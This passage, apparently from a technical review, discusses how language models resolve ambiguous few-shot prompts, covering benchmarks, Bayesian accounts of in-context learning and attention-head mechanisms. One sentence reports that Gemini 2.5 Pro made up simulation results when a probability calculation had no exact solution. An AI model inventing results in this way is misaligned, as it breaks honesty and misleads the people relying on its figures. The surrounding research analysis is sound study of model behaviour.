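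Neither model had a clear preference on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the label could track toxicity or another feature, such as the religion or gender mentioned. An h-accuracy near 0.5 is consistent with several behaviours. The model may be guessing, or it may follow toxicity with one set of demonstrations and gender with another, which would be real instability. It could also give every comment the same label, since half of the test items have that label under either feature, although Si and colleagues calibrated the label probabilities to counter this. Averages over 1,200 items don't distinguish these cases, and only repeated runs with edited prompts would show whether individual answers change.

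### Animals or locations

AmbiBench, a benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues, tests how quickly a learner identifies the right task as it sees more examples. It has six features in three pairs: subject (human or animal) and location (indoor or outdoor); type of leader (religious or secular) and pronoun gender; and proper noun and negation. Every sentence has a value for both features in its pair, but only one feature determines whether the label is X or Y. The words "[category withheld]" in the instruction hide which one.

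Each model received 720 prompts of twenty examples and had to predict each label from the examples before it. Ninety-six people did the same task with one prompt each. For comparison, a Bayesian oracle guesses until the examples separate the two features, then answers perfectly.

The oracle's average curve follows from the design. The first example doesn't show which feature determines the label, because either could account for it. Each later example has an even chance of differing from the first in exactly one feature, which reveals the right one. After $n \ge 1$ examples, the oracle's expected accuracy is therefore $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 75% after two examples, 94% after four and 99.9% after ten. An ideal learner would do slightly better, since both features give the same label for half of all queries, and those need no guess.

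No model came close to this curve. The best model, text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the human participants. The participants did about as well as curie, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion. The other OpenAI models without human-feedback training did worse, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, so size alone didn't help.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from the comparison itself. The oracle considers only two features, whereas a person or model reading "The duck is in the canyon" could consider many others and would need examples to rule them out. Some of the smaller models also gave invalid labels such as Z in their early predictions. But much of the gap came from how the models used the examples. After fine-tuning on 272 ambiguous prompts about other features, davinci matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to outperform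 it on the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts brought no improvement.

AmbiBench also gives some evidence of which feature people choose by default. In a separate test, participants saw two labelled sentences that fit both features and a third, the query, that separated them, with the category still withheld. They scored about 50% overall, the same as guessing, but 100% when the hidden feature was negation. People seem to find "is not" hard to ignore. The same habit would make them consistently wrong when the hidden feature was the proper noun, because it is paired with negation and the two give opposite answers to the query.

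A model's default can also vary with the query. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two demonstrations of a command that creates online storage for a named person. Both people had Japanese names and both commands chose a data centre in Japan, so the location could be fixed or could depend on the name. The model switched to other regions, mostly in the US and Europe, far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek names. After one more demonstration with a name from one of these groups, it was almost perfect on other names from that group. A user who tested the two-demonstration prompt only on Greek names might have thought it safe.

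### One decisive demonstration

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) built prompts in which all but one of the demonstrations fit two rules. In one task, "a a" becomes "a a a a" and "h h" becomes "h h h h", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. The decisive demonstration starts with three letters, and its output has five if the rule is to add two or six if the rule is to double. Each of the five tasks had 360 prompts, and each rule was correct in half.

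When the prompt included the decisive demonstration, six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families almost always followed it, with few-shot accuracy of 94.8% or higher apart from one result of 85.5%. However, Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on each task to make sure they could do this, so the figures don't measure how often an off-the-shelf model would notice one decisive example among nine ambiguous ones.

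They then removed the decisive demonstration and retested Gemma-2-2B. They also checked whether attribution methods, which score how much each part of a prompt contributed to the answer, could find the decisive demonstration when it was present. The most direct method, input erasure, hides each demonstration in turn and measures the change in the answer's probability. With ten demonstrations, a random pick would be right 10% of the time.

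| Rule A or rule B | Accuracy without the decisive demonstration, when A is correct | Erasure ranks the decisive demonstration first |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 92.2% |
| Which verb, or which kind of object | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| Verb ending in "-ing", or first word "The" | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5% | 51.1% |

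In three of the tasks, Gemma followed rule A almost every time when nothing in the prompt favoured it. This default explains most of the erasure results. Rule A is correct in half of the prompts, so hiding the decisive demonstration in those prompts doesn't change the answer, and erasure finds the demonstration only in the other half. The add-or-multiply task had a weaker default, and erasure nearly always worked. The title-case task doesn't fit this pattern. Its default was also weaker, but erasure still found the decisive demonstration only half the time.

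Anyone who tests a prompt by deleting one demonstration at a time will likewise miss a decisive one that agrees with the model's default.

Other attribution methods were mostly less accurate. Gradient-based methods estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the input. The simplest of these worked best, but no method worked across all tasks and models. Asking a model to name the most helpful demonstration worked better with larger models and worse with longer prompts. Attribution was harder when models wrote out their reasoning. When the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B worked through the add-or-multiply task step by step, erasure assigned 82% of the credit to the model's own reasoning and ranked the decisive demonstration first only 11% of the time.

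### Does the stated rule match the answer?

A user who suspects a prompt is ambiguous could ask the model which rule it is following, but the usefulness of the reply depends on how well the rules models state match their behaviour. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with number sequences. The sequence 7, 11, 15 could continue with 19, if each term is $4x + 3$, or with another 15, if the rule combines $3x$ and 3 bit by bit. The prompt listed the possible kinds of rule, so a model could in principle recognise the ambiguity. Separate prompts asked for the next number and the rule.

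The rule each model stated reproduced both the sequence and the model's own continuation 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. If the models had picked independently among valid answers, the figures would have been 9% to 15%. Telling the models to choose at random when several rules fit made little difference. GPT-4's estimates of its own consistency were too low, and the other two models' estimates were too high.

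Beger and colleagues found a closer match between rule and answer in the ConceptARC puzzles, where the output grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. But the models gave the rule and the grid in a single response, so one could shape the other, whereas the number-sequence test used separate prompts. The higher figure is therefore weaker evidence that a rule stated after an answer would match it.

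Models can also apply a rule well but state it badly. In AmbiBench, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often failed to name the withheld category after twenty examples, although they were the best at applying it. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) ruled out ambiguity as the cause by checking that only one rule in the permitted set fit the 100 or 200 labelled examples they gave to four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically by adding irrelevant attributes or allowing too many values for the relevant ones. A model that describes the task wrongly may therefore still have chosen the right one.

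Asking a model for the rule also reveals nothing about its second choice. Bartsch and colleagues examined the probabilities text-davinci-003 assigned to possible continuations and found that the alternative correct numbers usually ranked above every incorrect one. For example, after 7, 11, 15, a model might answer 19 and state a matching rule while still giving a second 15 a substantial probability.

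## Do models weigh competing tasks as Bayes' rule would?

Under the Bayesian account, the prior and the demonstrations should determine the probabilities that a model assigns to competing answers, so measuring those probabilities is a more precise test than counting answers. Xiong and colleagues measured them in GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, using four sets of three or four tasks and 100 prompts per set. Each prompt mixed twenty demonstrations of every task in its set. In all four sets, each model typically assigned a non-negligible probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks, a result they call task superposition.

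The probabilities were often uneven, even though the demonstrations were balanced. On prompts that mixed capitals, continents and capitalised country names, GPT-3.5 gave the capital by far the highest probability. When the tasks were to write a sum in numerals, English, French or Spanish, Llama gave the highest probability to numerals and Qwen to English. For 91 + 83, Llama's probabilities for the four correct answers were 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%.

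An answer can get a low probability because the model does the task poorly, rather than because the task has a low posterior probability. In another set, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word, and much of their probability went to answers that fit none of the tasks. They may have been bad at finding last letters. The probability of an answer depends on both the posterior and the model's ability to do the task, and these experiments don't measure the two separately.

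### Twelve demonstrations against eight

A prompt with equal numbers of demonstrations per task is a weak test of the Bayesian account. If one latent task generated the whole prompt, with occasional mistakes, twenty demonstrations of each task would cancel out, as Sydney and Ankara did, and the posterior would return to the prior. An ideal predictor whose prior did not strongly favor one task would therefore show task superposition too, and GPT-3.5's bias toward capitals could reflect its prior.

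Uneven numbers are more revealing. Take two tasks, A and B, with equal priors, and a prompt with twelve demonstrations of A and eight of B. If each demonstration has a 1% chance of showing the other task's answer by mistake, the odds are

$$\frac{p(A \mid \text{prompt})}{p(B \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{99^{12}}{99^{8}} = 99^4 \approx 96{,}000{,}000.$$

The ideal predictor is almost certain of A, whereas a model that follows the proportions gives it 60%. Assuming more mistakes in the demonstrations barely narrows this gap. At an error rate of 10%, the ideal predictor's odds for A are still 6,561 to 1. They fall to 60:40 only at an error rate of about 47%, when each demonstration gives almost no information about the task. Even then, doubling the prompt to 24 and 16 demonstrations would raise the ideal predictor's probability of A to 69%, while the other model would stay at 60%.

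Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, with 86 million parameters, from scratch on tasks that each required returning the character in one position of an eight-character string. Every training prompt demonstrated a single task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed demonstrations for the second and sixth positions in varying proportions, and its probabilities roughly followed the mixing ratio. A second model, trained to add a fixed number to its input, did the same with a mixture of "add 2" and "add 6". Neither model behaved like a predictor that assumes one task per prompt and rare mistakes.

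Large pretrained models follow the proportions less closely. Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes sixty demonstrations of six arithmetic tasks, such as doubling or squaring a number. They used KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure the mismatch between the proportions and the probabilities the model gave each task. The mismatch shrank as the models grew, but the best result for an even mixture was still about 1.5. A model that gave 90% to one task and 2% to each of the other five would have about the same divergence.

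### A fresh task for each line

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the model doesn't assume one task per prompt. It may treat each line as having its own task, drawn in some unknown proportion. If every proportion is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the next line a probability of

$$p(A \mid \text{12 of A, 8 of B}) = \frac{12+1}{20+2} \approx 0.59$$

of being task A. Following the proportions is then almost exactly what an ideal predictor would do.

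This reply works even if the learner has only a slight prior belief in mixed prompts. With the 1% error rate, task A alone would produce this sequence of twelve and eight with probability $0.99^{12} \times 0.01^{8} \approx 9 \times 10^{-17}$. If each line has its own task, the probability is $12!\,8!/21! \approx 4 \times 10^{-7}$, over four billion times higher. A learner that expected one prompt in a million to be mixed would still conclude that this prompt was mixed. Pretraining text surely contains some lists that mix tasks, so a large model that follows the proportions is evidence only against the single-task assumption that Tong and colleagues build into their posterior, not against Bayes' rule.

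The reply works less well for the small GPT-2, which was trained without mixed prompts and so couldn't learn that they occur. But its training prompts contained no mistakes either, so a mixed prompt had zero probability under every task it had learned, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The model's behaviour on these prompts depends on how the network generalises, which the theory of an ideal predictor for its training data doesn't cover.

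Training can also make a transformer's predictions account for a possible change of task. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) describes transformers trained on prompts of thirty examples in which one linear rule replaced another partway through. Models without information about when the change would come hedged their predictions beforehand, then needed several examples of the new rule to adjust. When each training and test prompt contains a single task, transformers can come very close to the Bayesian ideal. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on several families of equations closely tracked the Bayesian average over them. Noisier examples slowed the identification of the right family, as the theory predicts.

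The two assumptions lead to very different predictions for ambiguous prompts. With one task per prompt, the demonstration Australia → Sydney raised the probability of New York from 0.10 to 0.92. Suppose instead that each line has its own task, and that the prior belief about the proportion of "largest city" lines also averages 0.10 but carries only as much weight as one demonstration. The same demonstration then raises the probability of New York to only 0.55, and it takes about ten such demonstrations to reach 0.92. A model that assumes a separate task for each line would be less sensitive to a single changed demonstration, but would need many more demonstrations to settle on the intended task.

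### Predictions after imagined examples

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a test that works under either assumption. Any Bayesian learner that considers the order of the demonstrations irrelevant must have the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the $i$-th example and $Z_{1:n}$ are the examples already in the prompt. The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate before example $n+k$. A model may change its prediction after generating its own examples, but the changes must average to zero because those examples contain no new information about the world.

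In the capitals example, New York has a probability of 0.10 after Japan and France. Suppose the model must first supply a city for Australia. It generates Sydney with probability 0.108, which would raise New York's probability to 0.917, and Canberra with probability 0.892, which would lower it to 0.001. The weighted average is still 0.10. If a real model's average were 0.15, asking about Australia first would have made New York more likely without adding any evidence about the task.

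A model that follows the proportions also passes this test. Starting from twelve A's and eight B's, it adds an A with probability 0.6 or a B with probability 0.4, so the expected share of A's remains 60%. Over a long run, its share of A's would usually settle between about 50% and 70%. A predictor that assumed one task would answer with A almost every time. Xiong and colleagues report that models tend to converge on one task after generating the first token, but this is unsurprising within a single answer, because a sum that begins in French has to end in French. Having a model answer many new queries in a row would better distinguish the two assumptions.

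Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave each model fifty random zeros and ones and had it continue the sequence. Over the next 25 digits, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 digits, they left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even over the shorter continuation of fifty numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the examples were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

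Falck and colleagues conclude from these results that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The shorter runs are stronger evidence for this than the longer ones, because small errors accumulate over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error within 100 steps. A few-shot prompt normally asks for only one answer, so errors have less chance to accumulate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further to follow instructions, so the argument that pretraining leads to Bayesian prediction doesn't fully apply to them.

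The failure can also be temporary. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. The model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and repeated answers to one question aren't demonstrations of a task. Still, many few-shot prompts contain only about five examples or fewer, the range in which this model was least consistent.

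### The cost of being slightly wrong

A model can fail an exact test of Bayesian behavior and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian learner. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian, because reordering the same examples changes their predictions. They therefore measured how much the deviations reduced predictive accuracy. After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's average loss in predicting the next digit was 0.020 bits higher than that of the ideal prediction. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.011 bits.

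They also tested whether the models were just copying the observed frequencies. After a single example, copying would give the symbol shown a probability of 100% and every other symbol zero. The Qwen models still gave some probability to symbols that hadn't appeared. With four examples drawn from four possible symbols, the models' predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies. With hundreds of examples, the two methods give nearly the same prediction, so this test only works with short prompts.

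A small average excess in log loss is less reassuring for ambiguous prompts. If the ideal probability of New York is 45% and a model gives it 55%, the excess is only 0.029 bits, but the model's top answer is wrong by the Bayesian standard. When two answers are nearly tied, a model can be almost ideal on average and still change its top answer for no good reason.

### Does belief change suddenly?

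Random digits test whether a model can estimate a proportion. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied something closer to a choice between tasks. Their prompts asked whether the model would say various statements, and the demonstrations answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave these answers a low probability. Bigelow and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations to as many as 128 and fitted the log-odds of the persona's answer with

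$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $b$ is the prior log-odds and $\gamma$ is the strength of the first demonstration. If $\alpha$ is zero, every demonstration adds the same amount, as in the odds calculations above. The best fit had a positive $\alpha$, which means that later demonstrations added less than earlier ones.

The formula matched the model's average behaviour very closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. These data weren't new personas, however. The experiments also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from each persona, and the held-out cases were different strengths of that push. The formula also predicted where the persona's answer would become the favourite, which happens at

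$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Bigelow and colleagues describe the change as sudden, because the probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. How sudden it is for someone adding one demonstration at a time depends on the discount. With invented values of $b = -4$ and $\gamma = 1$ and no discount, the answer reaches a tie after four demonstrations, and going from three to five raises its probability from 27% to 73%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tie comes after sixteen demonstrations, and the same rise requires going from nine to twenty-five. Each demonstration near the tie then adds only about three percentage points, although the top answer still flips at one particular demonstration.

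This smooth curve describes averages over many prompts. If individual prompts switched answers abruptly, each at a different point, their average could still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw data. Every demonstration also favoured the persona, so the results show how a model overcomes a strong prior, but are weaker evidence about prompts in which most demonstrations fit both tasks.

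### The right direction but the wrong amount

Other tests also suggest that models update in the right direction more reliably than by the right amount. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used biased coin flips to test models. They found that the models broadly followed Bayesian updates, and they attributed most deviations to poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026) reported less favourable results. When models received up to 100 flips, one per turn, their estimates usually moved towards the coin's true bias, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became far too confident. A poor prior can't easily explain overconfidence that persists after dozens of flips, so the updates themselves were probably too large.

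In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked newer models to identify one of eight invented protein classes from the results of experiments. The prompt gave the prior and everything needed to calculate the probability of each result. Without step-by-step reasoning, recent models often picked the most probable class but overestimated or underestimated its probability. With reasoning, their probabilities were nearly exact. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but it came close to the right answer once it could run code.

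Reasoning therefore helps with the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but even a model that reasons perfectly has to guess the probabilities to use, because a few-shot prompt doesn't supply them. For example, the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" doesn't show how often users want largest cities or how often they make mistakes.

The Bayesian account is therefore a good guide to which way a demonstration will push a model, and to why a strong prior takes more demonstrations to overcome, but it doesn't reliably predict exact probabilities. Real models discount later demonstrations, can change their predictions after generating their own examples, and don't always treat a prompt as having a single task. For example, Australia → Sydney should make New York more likely, but it won't necessarily multiply the odds by 99.

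## What happens inside the model when tasks compete?

Several groups have traced how demonstrations shape the answers of models small enough to analyze internally. They can explain in fair detail how a model identifies the demonstrations that show which task is intended, but much less fully how it ends up performing the wrong one.

### Attention heads and function vectors

A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. At every position, each head computes three smaller vectors, called a query, a key and a value. "Search vector" is a less confusing name for the first, because "query" also means the new input at the end of a few-shot prompt. The head compares the search vector at the current position with the keys at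 earlier positions. The more closely a key matches, the more of the value from its position the head adds to the current position's vector.

Researchers use activation patching to find out what an attention head contributes. They run the model on one prompt, save some of its internal values, and substitute them for the corresponding values while the model processes a different prompt. If the answer changes, the saved values carried information that affects the answer.

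Function vectors came out of experiments of this kind. Researchers usually start with prompts whose outputs are shuffled among the inputs, so the prompts no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over proper prompts and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes. The heads with the largest effects are the function-vector heads (20 to 70 of them in the models discussed below). The function vector is the sum of their outputs at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Adding it to another prompt can make the model do the task. For example, an antonym function vector can produce antonyms in a prompt with no antonym demonstrations (Han-yu Wang, 2026, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*).

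*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a different method, selecting the heads whose output on a task differs most from their average output on ordinary text. According to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), researchers still disagree about which activations represent a task. A finding about function vectors therefore concerns only one way of locating the task inside a model.

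### Clear demonstrations among ambiguous ones

Bakalova and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, moves information from the demonstrations to the last position in the prompt. They blocked links between positions by substituting keys and values from a prompt of random words, then checked which links the model did not need.

In the simplest route, each input passes information to its own output, and each output passes information to the last position, so the model processes each demonstration separately. With ten demonstrations, this route alone was nearly enough for past tenses and copying, but restricting the model to it cut accuracy on capitals from 88% to 41%. Letting each demonstration also receive information from the one before it brought accuracy back to 80%. For capitals, these extra links mainly carried information about the types of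 input and output, such as countries or cities. That would help a model choose between capitals and currencies, but not between capitals and largest cities, which have the same types of input and output.

The ambiguity test used the past-tense task. Some demonstrations had verbs such as "let", which also fit copying, and the rest had verbs such as "make", which don't. The table gives accuracy for the full model and for three versions with some links blocked. The separators are the tabs and line breaks between words.

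| Demonstrations | Ambiguous | Full model | No links through separators | Each alone, plus links between neighbours | Each alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 96% | 92% | 93% | 84% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | 2 | 66% | 47% | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 10 | 3 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 98% | 98% | 93% | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 95% | 85% | 68% | 56% |

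For the full model, the number of clear demonstrations seems to matter more than their share. Accuracy was 66% with one clear demonstration and two ambiguous ones, and 95% with three clear and seven ambiguous, although the share of clear demonstrations was about the same. With one clear demonstration alone, the model scored 62%, so adding two ambiguous ones made little difference. The test set had only 100 words, so a gap of four points could easily be chance. Bayes' rule also predicts that adding ambiguous demonstrations makes little difference.

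When each demonstration was processed alone, accuracy fell from 93% to 56% as the number of ambiguous demonstrations rose from zero to seven, and most of the wrong answers were copies of the query. The links between demonstrations are evidently needed to stop "let → let" from counting in favour of copying.

The links could do this in at least two ways. A pair such as "let → let" could come to represent the past tense because "make → made" came before it, or "make → made" could have more influence because of the ambiguous pairs around it. Bakalova and colleagues tested both possibilities by patching what the last position received from each group of demonstrations. They used prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous, and a version of the model that kept only the important links and scored 90%.

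Replacing the ambiguous demonstrations' activations with ones from an entirely ambiguous prompt left accuracy at 90%, so the answer didn't depend on information those demonstrations had picked up from the clear ones. Doing the same to the clear demonstrations cut accuracy to 2%. More surprisingly, replacing the clear demonstrations' activations with those of equally clear demonstrations from a prompt with no ambiguous ones cut accuracy to 46%.

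So "make → made" does more to establish the past tense when the model has processed it alongside pairs like "let → let". In the odds calculation, a diagnostic demonstration multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever surrounds it, so Gemma may reach similar answers by a different method. But patching combines activations that no real prompt would produce together, and this mismatch could account for part of the drop behind the 46% figure.

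### A weighted sum of demonstrations

Wang and colleagues, a group that includes Bakalova, then asked how a single prompt's function vector is put together. For each demonstration, they blocked the last position's access to all the others and computed a function vector $v_i$ from that demonstration and the query alone. They found that the full vector is close to a weighted sum,

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i,$$

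where each weight $w_i$ belongs to a position in the prompt and is the same for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925 on every task, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

That number overstates the evidence for the theory a little, because the similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85 when Wang and colleagues used demonstration vectors from other prompts for the same task. Much of a function vector is common to all prompts for a task, and only the rest depends on the demonstrations. A causal test gives more convincing evidence, since adding the reconstructed vector to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect on the answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a similar conjecture, that a task vector is a linear combination of the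 demonstrations and acts like one representative example. A sum could also represent several tasks at once, which would fit the task superposition that Xiong and colleagues observed.

Under Bayes' rule, an ambiguous demonstration multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged. In a weighted sum, it reduces the influence of the other demonstrations, because each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute. If ten demonstrations received equal attention and seven were ambiguous, those seven would supply 70% of the mixture. To come close to the Bayesian answer, the model has to move attention away from the ambiguous demonstrations.

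Wang and colleagues prove that in an idealised transformer with one layer, one head and two possible tasks, ambiguous demonstrations always receive less attention than clear ones in the same prompt. The proof assumes that the model has the best settings and does better than chance.

Gemma-2 2B also pays more attention to clear demonstrations when the demonstrations are linked. Wang and colleagues gave it a past-tense test in which three of the ten demonstrations were clear. With all links between demonstrations blocked, the clear ones received 32% of the attention, close to an even split's 30%. With the links restored, they received 61%, or about 20% each, compared with under 6% for each ambiguous demonstration. On ordinary tasks with long prompts, the links instead spread attention more evenly by reducing the model's tendency to favour the last few demonstrations.

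Restoring the links also changed the fitted weights in the sum. In a five-demonstration version of the past-tense test, the second and fourth demonstrations were clear, and their weights rose from 0.21 to 0.39 and from 0.32 to 0.50. The weight of the last demonstration, which was ambiguous, fell from 0.35, the largest of the five, to almost zero.

The heads could produce much of this result simply by attending more to pairs whose output differs from the input. In four of the five ambiguous tasks that Wang and colleagues used, the ambiguous demonstrations are those whose output is identical to the input, such as "let → let" or "menu → menu". A head that attends more to changed pairs would therefore shift its attention toward the demonstrations that separate the tasks, without comparing any tasks.

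The remaining task, translation into Japanese, is a better test, because university → 大学 changes the word whether the target language is Japanese or Chinese. Attention shifted much less there. Wang and colleagues measured how evenly it was spread on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. With ten demonstrations, restoring the links lowered this from 0.992 to 0.976 for Japanese, but from 0.983 to 0.881 for past tenses. The fitted weights for Japanese did still move towards the clear demonstrations, so a preference for changed words is probably not the whole story. Capitals and largest cities resemble the Japanese case, since under both tasks the output usually differs from the input. (Singapore is one of the few exceptions.)

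### Moving attention or changing content

Links between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing the search vectors and keys, which determine how attention is distributed, or by changing the values, which are the content that attention collects. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues built four function vectors for each setting, one for each combination of attention from the model with or without links and values from the model with or without links.

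Let $F(a, v)$ be the accuracy after adding one of these vectors to prompts without demonstrations. Here $a$ is 1 if the attention comes from the linked model and 0 if not, and $v$ is the same for the values. The contribution of attention is then

$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big].$$

This is the gain from linked attention, averaged over the two versions of the values. Swapping the roles of attention and values gives the contribution of the values.

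Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on six models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using the five ambiguous tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements of the demonstrations, for 180 settings in all. They counted a contribution only if it was at least five percentage points.

| Contribution of at least five points | Ambiguous tasks (180 settings) | Ordinary tasks (90 settings) |
|---|---|---|
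| Attention only | 93 | 25 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |

On ambiguous tasks, attention made a difference in 146 settings and values in 56. In the largest model of each family, values made a difference in only 4 of 60 settings. The links matter less on ordinary tasks and often had no sizeable effect of either kind there.

This helps to explain the 46% in Bakalova and colleagues' patching test. They replaced keys and values together, so the test couldn't show which of the two mattered, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the keys did. A clear demonstration taken from a prompt with no ambiguous demonstrations may have good content but lack the key that would make it stand out among ambiguous ones.

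It also explains an earlier result that looks contradictory. When Bakalova and colleagues took ordinary prompts and swapped in keys or search vectors from other prompts for the same task, accuracy barely changed. Every demonstration in an ordinary prompt shows the same task, so it hardly matters which one receives the attention.

The last position's search vector depends on both the demonstrations and the new input. To see which of them directs attention to the clear demonstrations, Wang and colleagues computed search vectors from prompts with one or the other replaced. When they replaced the demonstrations with ones from an unrelated task, attention shifted from clear demonstrations to ambiguous ones, and the function vector usually got much worse. When they replaced the new input, the main effect was less attention to demonstrations overall.

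The exception was capitalisation, where "Jupiter → Jupiter" fits both copying and capitalising, while "indigo → Indigo" fits only capitalising. Replacing the new input disrupted the choice of demonstrations more than replacing the demonstrations did. This is plausibly because a lower-case input looks like "indigo" and unlike "Jupiter", so a head could find the clear demonstrations by resemblance alone. The exception also counts against the explanation that replacing ten demonstrations had a larger effect on the other tasks simply because it changed far more of the prompt than replacing one word. If that were the reason, it should have had a larger effect on capitalisation too.

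The search vector may not need to represent the exact task. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues took search vectors from prompts that repeated each input or swapped inputs and outputs. The results were often within a few points of those from the original prompt. Demonstrations on roughly the right subject may be enough to produce a search vector that directs attention, with the keys of the clear demonstrations providing the other information needed.

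### Heads that name the task

All of this concerns prompts with clear demonstrations, and mostly prompts the model gets right. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines failures. Its main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Yang and colleagues translated the output of each attention head directly into the words it most resembles. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, these words describe the task. On antonym prompts, for example, they include "opposite" and "reverse". Other heads, called retrieval heads, yield the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Strengthening the lexical task heads made more retrieval heads yield the correct answer and corrected the model's answers on some prompts where it had failed.

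Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt had an instruction or demonstrations. When Yang and colleagues copied the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", they recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. In 14 of the tasks, accuracy and the strength of these heads increased together as the prompt gained demonstrations. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be one way a model accumulates evidence, in line with the belief curves Bigelow and colleagues fitted.

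Yang and colleagues describe lexical task heads as only part of how a model represents a task, and these heads are largely separate from function-vector heads. We therefore can't assume that their results and those of Wang and colleagues describe successive stages of the same mechanism.

Yang and colleagues use two examples to argue that an ambiguous prompt activates the heads of a competing task. They attribute both failures to ambiguity, but only one of the prompts leaves the task open. Liu and colleagues avoided mixing the two cases by using only demonstrations that fit exactly one permitted rule.

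### Zero per cent on the number lists

In the first example, the intended rule is to choose the even number from a short list. The model chose the even number 94% of the time when given a control prompt containing [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4. Its accuracy on the same new lists was 0% when given an ambiguous prompt containing [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4.

Both demonstrations in the ambiguous prompt also fit "choose the first number", so nothing in it singles out even numbers. The 0% is a score against an intention that the prompt doesn't express. Nor does it indicate instability. A model that wavered between two numbers would have been right about half the time. To score zero, it must have avoided the even number on every list, which suggests a very strong feature bias towards position. (The sample query that Yang and colleagues print, [6, 1], can't have been typical of the test, because 6 is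 both first and even.)

The two prompts differ only in the order of two numbers, but accuracy is 0% with [4, 3] and 94% with [3, 4]. The demonstration [3, 4] → 4 rules out "choose the first number", which explains a change that looks like alarming prompt sensitivity out of context. The model switched from a strong default after one piece of contrary evidence, as an ideal Bayesian predictor with a strong prior would.

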